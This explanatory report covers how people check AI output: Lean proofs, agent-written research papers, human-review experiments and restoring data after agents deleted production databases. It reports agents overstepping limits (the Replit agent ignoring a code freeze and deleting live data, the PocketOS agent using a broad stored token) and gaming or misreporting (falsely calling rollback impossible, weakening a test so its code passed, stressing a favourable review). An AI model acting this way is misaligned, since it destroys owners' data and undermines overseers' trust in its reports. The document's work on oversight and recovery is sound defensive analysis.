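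The mistake is harder to spot in research papers because the statement may depend on dozens of definitions. If the agent wrote some of those definitions, the reader has to check them too.

The reader also has to check the axioms. Lean lets authors add their own, so an author who can't prove the hardest step can declare it an axiom and prove everything else. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on. Most mathematics in Lean needs only three standard ones, and a reader should ask why a proof uses any others.

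Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof. When OpenAI published ten earlier results with Lean proofs in August 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that the files had a "sorry" count of zero and took this to mean that every step was fully verified. The count rules out these placeholders but not added axioms, so a reader also needs the list of axioms.

One way to guard against a wrong theorem statement is to have someone other than the prover write it first. In an online discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) recommends "challenge files", which state the theorem but leave the proof blank. Software can then check whether a submitted proof proves exactly that theorem. Rute warns that the challenge file may contain a mistake, and that one of the comparison tools was still in testing at best.

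Epoch AI used 68 problems for a similar purpose. Google's Formal Conjectures project had already translated 50 of them into Lean, and Epoch had an AI translate the other 18. Epoch cautions that it has no Lean experts and that errors may remain.

Independent statements are easiest to get for famous problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians suspect OpenAI's model posed some of its own questions. If they are right, nobody else could have written the statements for those questions in advance, so a mathematician has to compare each statement with the paper's claim.

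Even a correct statement with standard axioms may be unimportant or already proved. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* describes mathematicians' complaints about the academic standards of the ten August results, all of which had passed Lean's checks. Lean cannot check whether a paper properly credits earlier work.

### The results without a formal proof

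About 42% of the main results in the October release have a Lean proof, according to Infobae. For the rest, readers have a written argument and OpenAI's assurance. The company calls the manuscripts raw research data and acknowledges that some results without formal proofs may contain errors. OpenAI's earlier *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents its model's attempts at ten research-level problems and likewise cautions that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review".

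The first errors came to light within a day. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated a central argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) adds that the company revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims. Outsiders had barely begun to read the rest of the 722 manuscripts, so the three withdrawals can't be used to calculate an error rate.

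Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits OpenAI's internal audit with finding the sign error, but Infobae, relaying Scientific American, credits experts who examined the papers.

The independent checks reported so far come from individual mathematicians reading papers close to their own work. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems, which makes its proof hard to check by reading, even for people who know the problem well.

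Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve, which would help readers judge the unformalised results. A finished proof is fairly strong evidence if the model usually reports when it is stuck, but much weaker evidence if it often produces convincing but wrong proofs that somebody then filters out. Readers can't tell which is the case from the 722 manuscripts alone.

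Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told reporters that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first. Waiting for the checks may not have delayed the announcement by much. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI said it took 88 hours to develop its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and 17 more to formalise and verify the proof. Those times are for a single result, and other areas of mathematics may be harder to translate into Lean.

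Until formal proofs are available, someone who builds on one of these papers should note which version they used. OpenAI records corrections as new versions and keeps the old ones public, so a person who relied on a withdrawn paper on 6 October can find out what changed, but only if they kept a record like the third part of Hu and colleagues' receipt.

### Why the original authors rejected two agents' papers

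Most research can't end in a formal proof. A study of how AI models behave, for example, depends on which data the researchers chose, what they measured and how far they generalised. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on such work by giving them the research questions of two unpublished papers, with no way to look up the answers. The papers' authors then graded the results as they would a submission to a leading conference.

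One question was about the personas a language model can adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed in character. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credit, additional computing credit, and web access. Both agents finished a paper. The authors rejected both papers, giving the personas paper 2 out of 6 ("Reject") and the detection paper 1 ("Strong Reject").

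The authors could base their decisions on the finished papers and their own knowledge of the subject. In the personas paper, David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute looked for reasons behind the choice of data and found none. The agent had studied five traits that appeared hand-picked, its training data was small, and one of its measures looked circular. He concluded that the results came from choices made after the fact.

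Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto compared the detection paper's conclusion with its experiments. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't help, and concluded that no such signal would. Nguyen called this "a huge leap". He also found no original positive contribution in the paper, which he could recognise only because he knew the earlier work.

The agents' records would not have changed either verdict. Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' code and the raw record of the models' calls, and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents had also supplied a script to reproduce all their results. Rerunning it would have confirmed the numbers, but not whether the agents had run the right experiments.

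The logs helped explain what had gone wrong. The agent on the personas question had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after 5, when its first quick tests looked promising. It then used only about a third of its model credit. Anyone who read its paper with this timeline would have good reason to doubt that it had considered the alternatives.

The agents also had AI systems review their drafts, and these reviews included many of the same objections the authors raised. The final AI review of the detection paper included almost exactly Nguyen's criticism, that a negative result for six hand-designed statistics doesn't rule out the others. But the AI reviews mixed the most damaging problems with many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

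One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports, but the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. A person relying on an agent's research should ask for every review, because the agent may overemphasize the favourable one. Kirgis and colleagues can't say whether the AI reviewers could tell good research from bad, because the reviewers were given only two bad papers.

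The study has other limits. The authors knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The team repeated one of the two tasks with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found similar failures, but has not yet tested newer models such as Opus 5.

Each review also took an expert days, so the study covers only two papers. Africa and Nguyen had both spent months on the questions they judged. People usually give an agent a research question to avoid that work, so they will have to judge the answer with much less knowledge.

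## Experiments on people who check AI work, and what a review record should hold

Africa and Nguyen rejected the agents' papers because they knew the subjects well and took days over each review. A shop owner checking an agent's new price list, or a developer checking its bug fix, usually has a few minutes. An evidence bundle is supposed to help such people decide well. Researchers have tested whether it does by giving people AI output that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they accept wrong output or reject correct output. Some researchers also vary the evidence that comes with the output.

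### Explanations, effort and forced decisions

Experiments have mostly failed to find that explanations help people reject an AI's wrong answers. Many people had expected them to help, because a person who sees the AI's reasons could spot the bad ones. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, a 2022 paper, suggests that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. They have little reason to study an explanation if checking it takes as long as doing the task.

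The researchers tested this by varying the effort required and the reward. When they made the task harder to do alone, people used the explanations and accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's answer. When they made the explanations harder to understand, people accepted more wrong answers. Paying a bonus for good work also reduced overreliance. People who accept wrong answers may therefore be saving effort on purpose.

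Another approach is *cognitive forcing*, in which the interface makes people think for themselves, for example by asking for their decision before showing the AI's. Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021 that this can reduce overreliance. Shi and DiFranzo add that an interruption helps only if it makes people think, because otherwise it just adds a click.

Later work looked at chatbots that explain their answers without being asked. In the smaller of two studies in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 16 people answered factual questions with ChatGPT's help. They ended up with its wrong answer in 9 of 13 cases and rejected its right answer in 1 of 34. Sources helped when people opened them. For example, ChatGPT got the size of a Go board wrong in a question about doubling grains of rice on each square. One participant believed the answer at first, then checked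 the sources and corrected it. Over the whole study, participants avoided a wrong answer from ChatGPT 11 times, and had checked sources in 7 of those cases.

The larger study used a fictional assistant called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Explanations made people agree with Theta more often whether it was right or wrong, while sources made them agree less often with its wrong answers. When Theta gave an explanation but no sources, people accepted 82.8% of the wrong answers and rejected 21.8% of the right ones. The researchers kept only questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot had answered correctly, so the wrong answers may have looked more plausible than in everyday use.

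### Checking what an agent did

An agent's work is harder to check than a chatbot's answer because there are many steps to read. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three 12-person studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web for its user. Magentic-UI's trace lists every step, with summaries and screenshots.

In the opening study, one task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong result. The most common cause, which affected six participants, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one. Three of the six noticed but still didn't find the correct answer.

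The researchers then tried shorter summaries. People caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a cited text, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary was tested on different tasks, so the comparison is rough. But a flowchart mostly shows the agent's process, and people who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable.

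The final study compared the ordinary trace with a new screen that linked the list of requirements to the matching steps and screenshots. Each of 12 new participants judged four answers with each, and half the answers were wrong. Judging from the published figures, participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each. They rejected two right answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new screen.

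With the new screen, people who correctly found an error took an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. But people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it, at 4.8 on a 7-point scale, up from 3.6. One likely reason is that the screen based its ticks on the agent's own account, so participants saw a green tick beside a requirement even when the agent had wrongly reported meeting it.

With only 24 wrong answers per version, the study could have missed a modest improvement. Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the screens.

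### Checking code

Programmers can also check code through *assertions*, lines that state what must be true of a program's result and raise an error if it isn't. A reviewer could read one short assertion instead of the whole program, if people can tell right assertions from wrong ones. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested whether they can by asking 86 Python programmers to judge ten AI-written assertions each.

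Participants accepted 51.0% of the wrong assertions, which is no better than chance, and rejected 26.1% of the right ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether or not they were right.

One of the programs returns the items that two lists share, each appearing once. For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the right result is a single 1. The wrong assertion required two 1s, because the first list contains two. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong.

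Some assertions came with a plain-English comment explaining them. The comments did not improve accuracy overall, even when they described the assertion exactly, and reading an exact comment added about 20 seconds. When a comment left out one of the assertion's conditions, programmers were less accurate than with an exact comment and more confident than with no comment.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six small Python tasks and a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect but passed the supplied checks. Although the researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions, participants handed in the defective code in 43 of 71 cases. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

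In 65 of the 71 cases, they had looked for problems beyond running the supplied checks, such as by reading the code or asking the agent to check it. But only some of these checks could have exposed the defect. In one task, a program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill, but the agent's code ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example couldn't reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

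The researchers followed each case from testing to repair. In 40 cases, participants tested a risk specific to the task. In 35 of those they produced evidence of the defect, in 30 they recognised it, and in 26 they fixed it. Two more people fixed the defect in other ways, for a total of 28. Five people had the evidence on their screen and misread it.

Scrutiny also faded quickly. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came right after a task in which the supplied checks had visibly failed, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The latter group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

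| Study and evidence | Wrong output accepted | Right output rejected |
|---|---|---|
| *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ChatGPT | 9 of 13 (69%) | 1 of 34 (3%) |
| Same paper, Theta with explanation only | 82.8% | 21.8% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, ordinary trace | 11 of 24 (46%) | 2 of 24 (8%) |
| Same study, linked requirements | 11 of 24 (46%) | 0 of 24 |
| Kaufman and colleagues, with and without comments | 51.0% | 26.1% |
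| Dissanayake and colleagues, hidden defects | 43 of 71 (61%) | Not reported |

The tasks differ too much to rank the studies, and the researchers chose errors that were hard to see. But in every row that gives both rates, people were more likely to accept wrong output than to reject right output. Giving people more evidence didn't reliably change this. Opening a source helped because people could find information there that contradicted the AI. A tidy account of the AI's own reasoning mostly made them more confident.

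### What a check is worth

The 2022 work leads to a simple hypothesis: evidence helps when checking it costs less than redoing the task. The price list shows how this works in numbers. Suppose that redoing the list takes the owner 60 minutes, that 1 list in 10 is wrong, and that a wrong list costs her 1,000 minutes of refunds and corrections if she misses it. If she checks the list and finds a mistake, she redoes it. Her average cost per list is then:

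cost = *t* + *p* × [*d* × *r* + (1 − *d*) × *C*]

Here *t* is the time the check takes, *p* is the share of lists that are wrong, *d* is the share of wrong lists that the check catches, *r* is the time to redo a list, and *C* is the loss from a missed error. For now, we assume she never rejects a correct list.

| What the owner does | Calculation | Average cost in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every list unread | 0.1 × 1,000 | 100 |
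| Redoes every list | 60 | 60 |
| Reads the transcript for 40 minutes and catches half the wrong lists | 40 + 0.1 × (0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 1,000) | 93 |
| Reads a summary for 5 minutes and catches half | 5 + 0.1 × (0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 1,000) | 58 |
| Compares prices with the supplier's sheet for 5 minutes and catches 90% | 5 + 0.1 × (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 1,000) | 20 |

Reading the transcript takes less time than redoing the list, but the owner still misses half the errors, so she loses more time overall. The summary takes an eighth as long to read, but saves her only two minutes overall compared with doing the job herself. The price comparison is as quick to read as the summary and exposes most of the mistakes, which cuts her average total to 20 minutes, including time lost to missed errors.

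So the hypothesis needs a second condition, that a quick check is worthwhile only if its result would be different when the work is wrong. The new screen in the Magentic-UI study made checking faster but didn't help people catch more errors. If the owner's five-minute check caught only 39% of wrong lists, the rate at which Dissanayake's participants fixed hidden defects, she would lose an average of 68 minutes per list and would be better off redoing every one.

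The owner would also lose time by rejecting correct lists. If she sent back 26% of them, as the programmers did with correct assertions, she would spend another 0.9 × 0.26 × 60 = 14 minutes per list on average, even with the good comparison.

How much checking is worthwhile also depends on how often the agent is wrong. If only 1 list in 100 were wrong, accepting every list unchecked would lose 10 minutes per list on average, slightly less than reading the summary would. The price comparison would still save time, but less than 4 minutes. People who check less as agents improve may therefore be sensible, if they estimate the error rate and the consequences of a missed error roughly correctly.

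### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its developers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 active in at least three months, the average number of pull requests per month rose from 21.2 before the target to 44.3, a 2.09-fold increase.

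The quality measures changed little. He and colleagues describe the share of pull requests that developers merged as essentially flat, although they report in a footnote that it fell from 91% to 85%. The share of *reverts* (changes that undo an earlier change) fell slightly.

The number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that a person approved without comment stayed at about half. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

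The flat revert rate is evidence against a large, sudden increase in bad changes that people noticed and undid, but it doesn't show whether reviewers were still catching mistakes. Developers revert a change only after somebody finds a problem with it, and people who read less code may find fewer problems. A high merge rate doesn't show it either, because the rate also stays high if reviewers become more lenient. Automated reviewers may have caught the defects that people used to catch, or those defects may still be in the program. He and colleagues had no data on failures in use or on how hard the code will be to maintain, and they say they can't rule out that quality fell.

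The company is also an unusually keen user of AI, with no limit on spending. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organisations and found a smaller difference. Someone other than the author had reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traceable AI use, and the median gap between these and pull requests with traceable AI use was 8.1 percentage points. The gap vanished when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI more than how reviewers treat AI-written code.

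To measure review quality, a company would need changes with known defects, like those Dissanayake and colleagues planted. It could then count how many of the defects its reviewers caught.

### The contents of a review record

For half the pull requests at that company, the record of a person's approval contained a name and a time but no comment. Such a record would be of very little help to somebody who later has to find out why a bad change went through.

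In *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* (The Regulatory Review, March 2026), technology manager Kostakis Bouzoukas proposes testing such records regularly. In a "proof drill", a team picks a recent case in which AI influenced the outcome and has to reconstruct it from its records within a fixed time. He suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some kinds of work. An outsider must be able to follow the resulting file from beginning to end, and the organisation has to repair any gaps and repeat the test.

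His example is a firm that uses AI to sort customer complaints. An investigator asks why the firm gave one safety complaint a low priority. The firm can produce its ethics statement and an organisation chart, but no dated record that connects the complaint, the AI's output, any human review and the final decision.

Bouzoukas sets four requirements for the file. The fix for the shop's discount bug, in which the agent weakened a test so that its own code would pass, shows what each would contain:

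| Requirement | What it covers | Entry for the discount fix |
|---|---|---|
| Audit trail of what happened | The input, the output, the action taken and any human edits, all with times | 13:40 developer asks for a fix; 13:52 agent delivers it; 14:10 reviewer has the original tests run; 14:14 reviewer rejects the fix |
| System in force | The model, its instructions and settings, and who approved important changes to them | The agent's version, its standing instructions, and the rule that lets it edit test files |
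| Chain of reliance | The inputs that shaped the result, and where they came from | The customer's complaint, the hash of the starting version and the shop's original tests |
| Accountability and learning | Who was responsible, what they checked, how the system was performing and what changed afterwards | Reviewer's name; 2 original tests passed and 1 failed; that week's failure rate; the agent now needs approval to edit existing tests |

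The requirements cover what the reviewer checked, but not how independent the check was. If the agent had run its own four tests and reported four passes, the file could list that as a check.

Shi and DiFranzo want any claim that work is "verified" to name the validator (the person or program that checked it), the evidence the validator used, and how separate the validator was from the agent. For the discount fix, the entry would name the shop's build server, the original tests from the shop's repository, and the fresh container that the agent couldn't edit. They warn that the same system may do the work and produce the explanation and validation that people use to justify it.

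That happened in both agent experiments. Some of Dissanayake's participants asked the coding agent to check its own code, and the green ticks in the Magentic-UI study reflected the agent's own claims. A human reviewer is only partly independent if she has just the agent's summary to work from. A validator also needs the power to stop the work, because otherwise it can continue unchanged after a failed check.

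Different people need different parts of the record. A developer investigating the discount bug wants the full transcript, the errors and the state of the container. An auditor wants to know who had permission to do what, which rules applied at the time, and who decided. The shop owner needs a short account of what changed and what she can still undo. A customer who paid the wrong price may need only the charge that affected her, the name of the business responsible, and a way to get the charge corrected.

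Shi and DiFranzo recommend separate views for these groups, all linked to the same action number and the same record. The full transcript could expose other customers' data, and a short summary may leave out the step someone wants to dispute. With a shared number, an auditor can trace the owner's summary to the original entries.

### Whether an approval shows that anyone looked

A reviewer can fill in her name, open the file and click "approve" without reading anything. Every field in the record would then be accurate, but the record would still mislead anyone who relied on it.

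*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the file could contain any code.

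People who do answer the prompts also let bad actions through. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) took participants through a simulated day of 18 agent actions. Participants in the human-in-the-loop version approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they were asked about (40.3%).

The evidence for recording more of a reviewer's behaviour, such as how long the file was open, is weak. Dissanayake and colleagues fitted participants with eye-tracking glasses and a sensor watch, and neither gave a reliable sign that someone would catch a defect. Time was more informative. Participants who fixed the defect took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. They also spent more of that time without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. In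 an office, though, a reviewer who isn't typing may be away from their desk.

A better reply is to record what the check produced. For the billing program, a useful entry would be "charge of 30, refund of 30: expected 0, got 30". A reviewer who hasn't run the test can't honestly write that line, and a colleague can repeat the test in a minute. The colleague can also judge whether the test could have exposed the mistake, and may notice a bad result that the reviewer misread. If the agent chose the test, the record should include that too. Writing such an entry takes longer than a click, so it makes most sense where a missed error would be serious.

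Each approval should cover one exact action with all its details. Fewer and clearer prompts give people less reason to switch on automatic approval.

None of this can prove that a particular reviewer paid attention on a given occasion. But a company can measure how reliable its approvals are on average by secretly adding known defects to a few changes and removing them before release. An approval is good evidence that the code is right if reviewers catch 9 out of 10 defects, but the company shouldn't treat it as proof if they catch 4 out of 10, which is about the rate in Dissanayake's study. This is true even though a signature may appear to satisfy the EU law requiring human oversight of high-risk AI systems.

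## A deleted production database and the state it was restored to

Reviewers miss errors, and some actions take effect before anyone can review them. In both cases, the owner needs a saved state from before the error and good reason to think that restoring it will work. In July 2025, an AI agent deleted a company's live database and wrongly told the owner that he couldn't recover it.

SaaStr is a company that runs an online community for people who build software businesses. Its founder, Jason Lemkin, was making an app on Replit, a service where users describe the program they want and an agent writes it. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the program. By SaaStr's account, the agent kept making changes despite eleven warnings in capital letters. After nine days of work, some of the agent's database queries came back empty, and it responded by running commands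 that deleted the *production database*, which held the live data. The company lost records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried one anyway. In a post of 18 July, reproduced by LatestLY, he wrote that "the rollback did work", while Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual. The Stack quotes Replit's documentation at the time, which already described a rollback to an earlier checkpoint that included the database. The agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so it may have made up an answer.

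Replit had used one database for both testing and live data. Within days of the deletion, its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases, and the agent can now reach only the test database by default. Replit also made restoring easier, gave the agent the missing documentation, and planned a mode in which users can discuss changes without the risk of the agent making them. SaaStr pointed out that none of this enforces a code freeze, but the separate databases protect live data even when the agent ignores its instructions, as it had ignored eleven warnings.

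### A deletion that seemed to take the backups too

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. In April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, reported that a coding agent had deleted the company's production database and its backups in 9 seconds. Crane said that the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and that it deleted the data with a single request to Railway, the company that hosted it.

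While trying to fix an unrelated problem, the agent found a stored access token on the user's computer that gave access to everything in the Railway account. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that customers had 48 hours to undo a database deletion made on Railway's website. A deletion requested by a program took effect immediately and made the backups appear unavailable.

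The most recent backup Crane could find was three months old. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* describes how PocketOS began to rebuild its bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the data within days, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware. Railway keeps separate copies at another site in case of disaster, but Abdelwahab doesn't say whether it used them here.

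| | SaaStr, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How the agent reached live data | Testing and live data shared a database | A stored token covered the whole account |
| First answer about recovery | The agent called it impossible | The backups looked unavailable, and Railway first indicated that it couldn't help |
| What worked | The customer restored the data himself | Railway recovered the data |
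| Main change afterwards | Separate databases | A 48-hour delay on every deletion, including backups |

In both cases the first answer about recovery was wrong, and the owner had to find out the correct one during the emergency. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports a case with a worse outcome, in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's production database for a test one and backups saved only part of the data.

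### What makes a saved state known-good

A backup that nobody has tested is only a file that somebody hopes will work. It may lack a table, or it may need a password that was stored in the deleted database. A known-good state comes with a record of why people can rely on it. For a copy of the shop's database saved at 14:00, the record might look like this:

| What to record | Entry for the 14:00 state |
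|---|---|
| Which checks it passed | Opens in the shop's software; has all 1,200 products; order totals match payments |
| When it passed them | 14:04, with a hash of the copy |
| Who ran them | The backup server, without the agent |
| Where the copy is | With a different hosting company |
| Who can change or delete it | The backup account only; the server refused a test deletion with the agent's credentials |
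| Last rehearsal | Staff restored a copy to a spare server last Monday in 25 minutes |

Where backups are kept matters even when no agent is involved. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* recounts how Google Cloud deleted the systems of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund that had backups elsewhere. But a copy kept with another company is no safer from an agent that has credentials for both companies.

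Fully undoing an action also depends on events outside the saved copy. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever restores it must be able to do so without help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state. Crane could not meet the second condition because he needed Railway's help.

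A rehearsal should also resemble the situation in which people will need the restore. Waghmare and Sufi tested the documented way to undo a commit in Git, a widely used version-control program. It worked for ordinary commits, but when the commit completed a merge of two branches, the undo brought back the files and lost Git's record that a merge had been under way.

### Restoring the shop's database

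Suppose the shop saves its database every hour. At 14:20, an agent that was asked to halve the price of one discontinued lamp halves the prices of all 40 lamps. An employee notices at 17:00. The states saved at 15:00, 16:00 and 17:00 all contain the wrong prices, so the latest good one is from 14:00. If the shop restores that state and does nothing else, it loses every change made since:

17:00 − 14:00 = 3 hours

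At 30 orders an hour, that is 90 orders, of which 10 came in before the agent made its mistake and 80 afterward.

Saving copies more often would help very little. With a copy every 15 minutes, the latest good copy would be from 14:15, and the shop would still lose 2 hours and 45 minutes. If the employee had noticed at 14:40, even hourly copies would have limited the loss to 40 minutes.

The shop can recover the orders if it keeps a log of every change to the database, stored somewhere other than the database itself. Staff restore the 14:00 state on a spare server and go through the later entries in order:

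| Time | Entries in the log | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00–14:20 | 10 orders | Reapply them |
| 14:20 | 40 lamp prices halved | Reapply the change to the discontinued lamp only |
| 14:20–17:00 | 74 orders without wrongly priced lamps | Reapply them |
| 14:20–17:00 | 6 orders with wrongly priced lamps | Decide each one |

Staff can restore 84 orders unchanged from the log. Customers have already paid half price for the other six and received a confirmation, so somebody has to decide whether to honour the sale. Staff must also stop the software from charging cards and sending emails again while they reapply the orders.

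Since only 39 prices are wrong, the shop could instead leave the database running and correct those prices. A safe command would be "set this lamp back to 40 euros if it still costs 20". If an employee had corrected the lamp to 35 euros at 16:10, the command would not change it. Waghmare and Sufi tried this kind of conditional correction on a small database. It restored the old value without undoing later changes to other rows, and did nothing if somebody had since changed the same row.

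They found the same danger in whole-file restores. In all eight tests where a person had edited a file after the agent, restoring the saved copy erased the person's work. A merge, which compares the saved copy with both sets of edits, removed the agent's change and kept the person's when the two were in separate paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the decision to a person. In a database test, undoing the agent's work returned the database to its exact earlier state but deleted a row that somebody had added later. These were small tests built to expose particular problems, so they can't show how often restores destroy later work. But they show that matching the earlier state isn't enough to make a restore successful.

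Before changing anything, staff should stop the agent, cancel its credentials, and copy the damaged database, the logs and the transcript somewhere the restore can't overwrite. Abdelwahab warns that an agent tends to keep going after a mistake and can make things worse while trying to fix it. The copy of the database contains the 90 orders, so staff can recover them from it if the change log is incomplete.

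The transcript of the conversation with the agent needs a separate copy because a restore can erase it. According to Replit's 2025 documentation, its rollback also discarded any conversation with the agent after the restore point. A customer who rolled back before copying the transcript could therefore recover the data but lose the best record of why the agent deleted it. A reset at OpenAI likewise erased records relevant to its agents' July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

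### When the latest saved state is already wrong

The lamp prices all went wrong at once, but an error that spreads slowly is harder to undo. Suppose an agent updates the shop's stock counts every night, and from the 3rd of the month it subtracts returned goods instead of adding them. A few more counts go wrong each night. On the 12th, an employee finds a shelf full of lamps that the website lists as sold out.

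Nobody noticed the fault for nine days, so if the shop keeps its hourly copies for two days, every remaining copy contains the error. The copies all passed their checks, because the database opened, had all 1,200 products and matched the payments. Railway's new 48-hour delay wouldn't help either, because it protects customers from a deletion they notice quickly.

Suppose the shop also keeps one copy a day for 30 days. Staff need a test that exposes the fault, such as recalculating a few stock counts from the delivery, sales and return records. If the oldest copy passes and the newest fails, they test one near the middle, then repeat this with the half that must contain the first bad copy. They need at most five more tests to find it. This only works if every copy after the first bad one also fails, so the test should cover products with returns on the first night.

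The last good copy is nine days old, and restoring it would mean reapplying nine days of orders. It would be easier to keep the current database, recalculate the counts from the original records, and use the old copy to check the calculation. The shop can do this only if it kept both the original records and the old copy. So it needs to keep some copies for longer than an error is likely to stay hidden, and its routine checks should include the values that its agents change.

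### Rewind functions in coding agents

Some agent software can save and restore states during a task. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built software that saves a checkpoint each time the language model decides what to do next. Each checkpoint includes the files in the agent's working folder and the agent's *context*, the text the model works from. If the agent gets stuck, it can choose an earlier checkpoint. The software then restores the files and context, and adds the agent's notes on the failed attempt so that the agent doesn't repeat the mistake.

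In one task, an agent had to repair an astronomy program and then catalogue a set of image files, six of which were deliberately damaged and had to stay that way. It ran the cataloguing tool with the wrong setting, and the tool overwrote the six files with valid images. Without a rewind function, the agent made new damaged files, but their contents didn't match the originals. Restarting the task restored the originals but discarded the finished repairs, and none of 26 such attempts met every requirement. The agent with the rewind function returned to the moment before it ran the tool, kept its repairs and finished the task.

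Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 runs in which an agent had failed repeatedly and let it try again from the same point. It recovered in 8% of the runs when it continued from there, and in 30% when it could rewind. Across the full set of 82 tasks, the rewind function raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. When the software restored the context but not the files, the two no longer matched, and the success rate was only 43.9%, lower than with no rewind.

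In these tests, an automatic checker alerted the agent whenever its work failed. The agent in the lamp example had no such checker, so it would have had no reason to rewind at 14:20. The rewind function also covers only the working folder and can't reverse a request to an outside service, so it would not have brought back PocketOS's database.

### Undoing steps in outside services

Databases have long offered *transactions*, which group several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. The shop can't put its bank and its courier into one transaction, because each runs its own system. *POLAR* (2026) describes agent systems that use *compensating actions* instead. SagaLLM prepares a counteracting step for each step of a job and runs the counteracting steps in reverse order if something fails. If an agent reserved a bicycle, charged the customer's card and then failed to book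 a courier, the system would refund the card and then release the bicycle. STRATUS keeps a list of completed actions, and a separate undo agent works back through it.

A step taken to counteract an earlier action can also fail. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares several recovery systems and concludes that they all still depend on how the outside service handles an action that has already gone through. Restoring an agent to an earlier point can also cause a new error. If the agent paid a supplier after that point, the payment is no longer in its context and it may pay again. A system called ACRFence keeps a separate list of irreversible actions to prevent this.

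Such tools are still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, reports that rollback was the rarest capability it found, and that the ability to reverse outside effects was even rarer.

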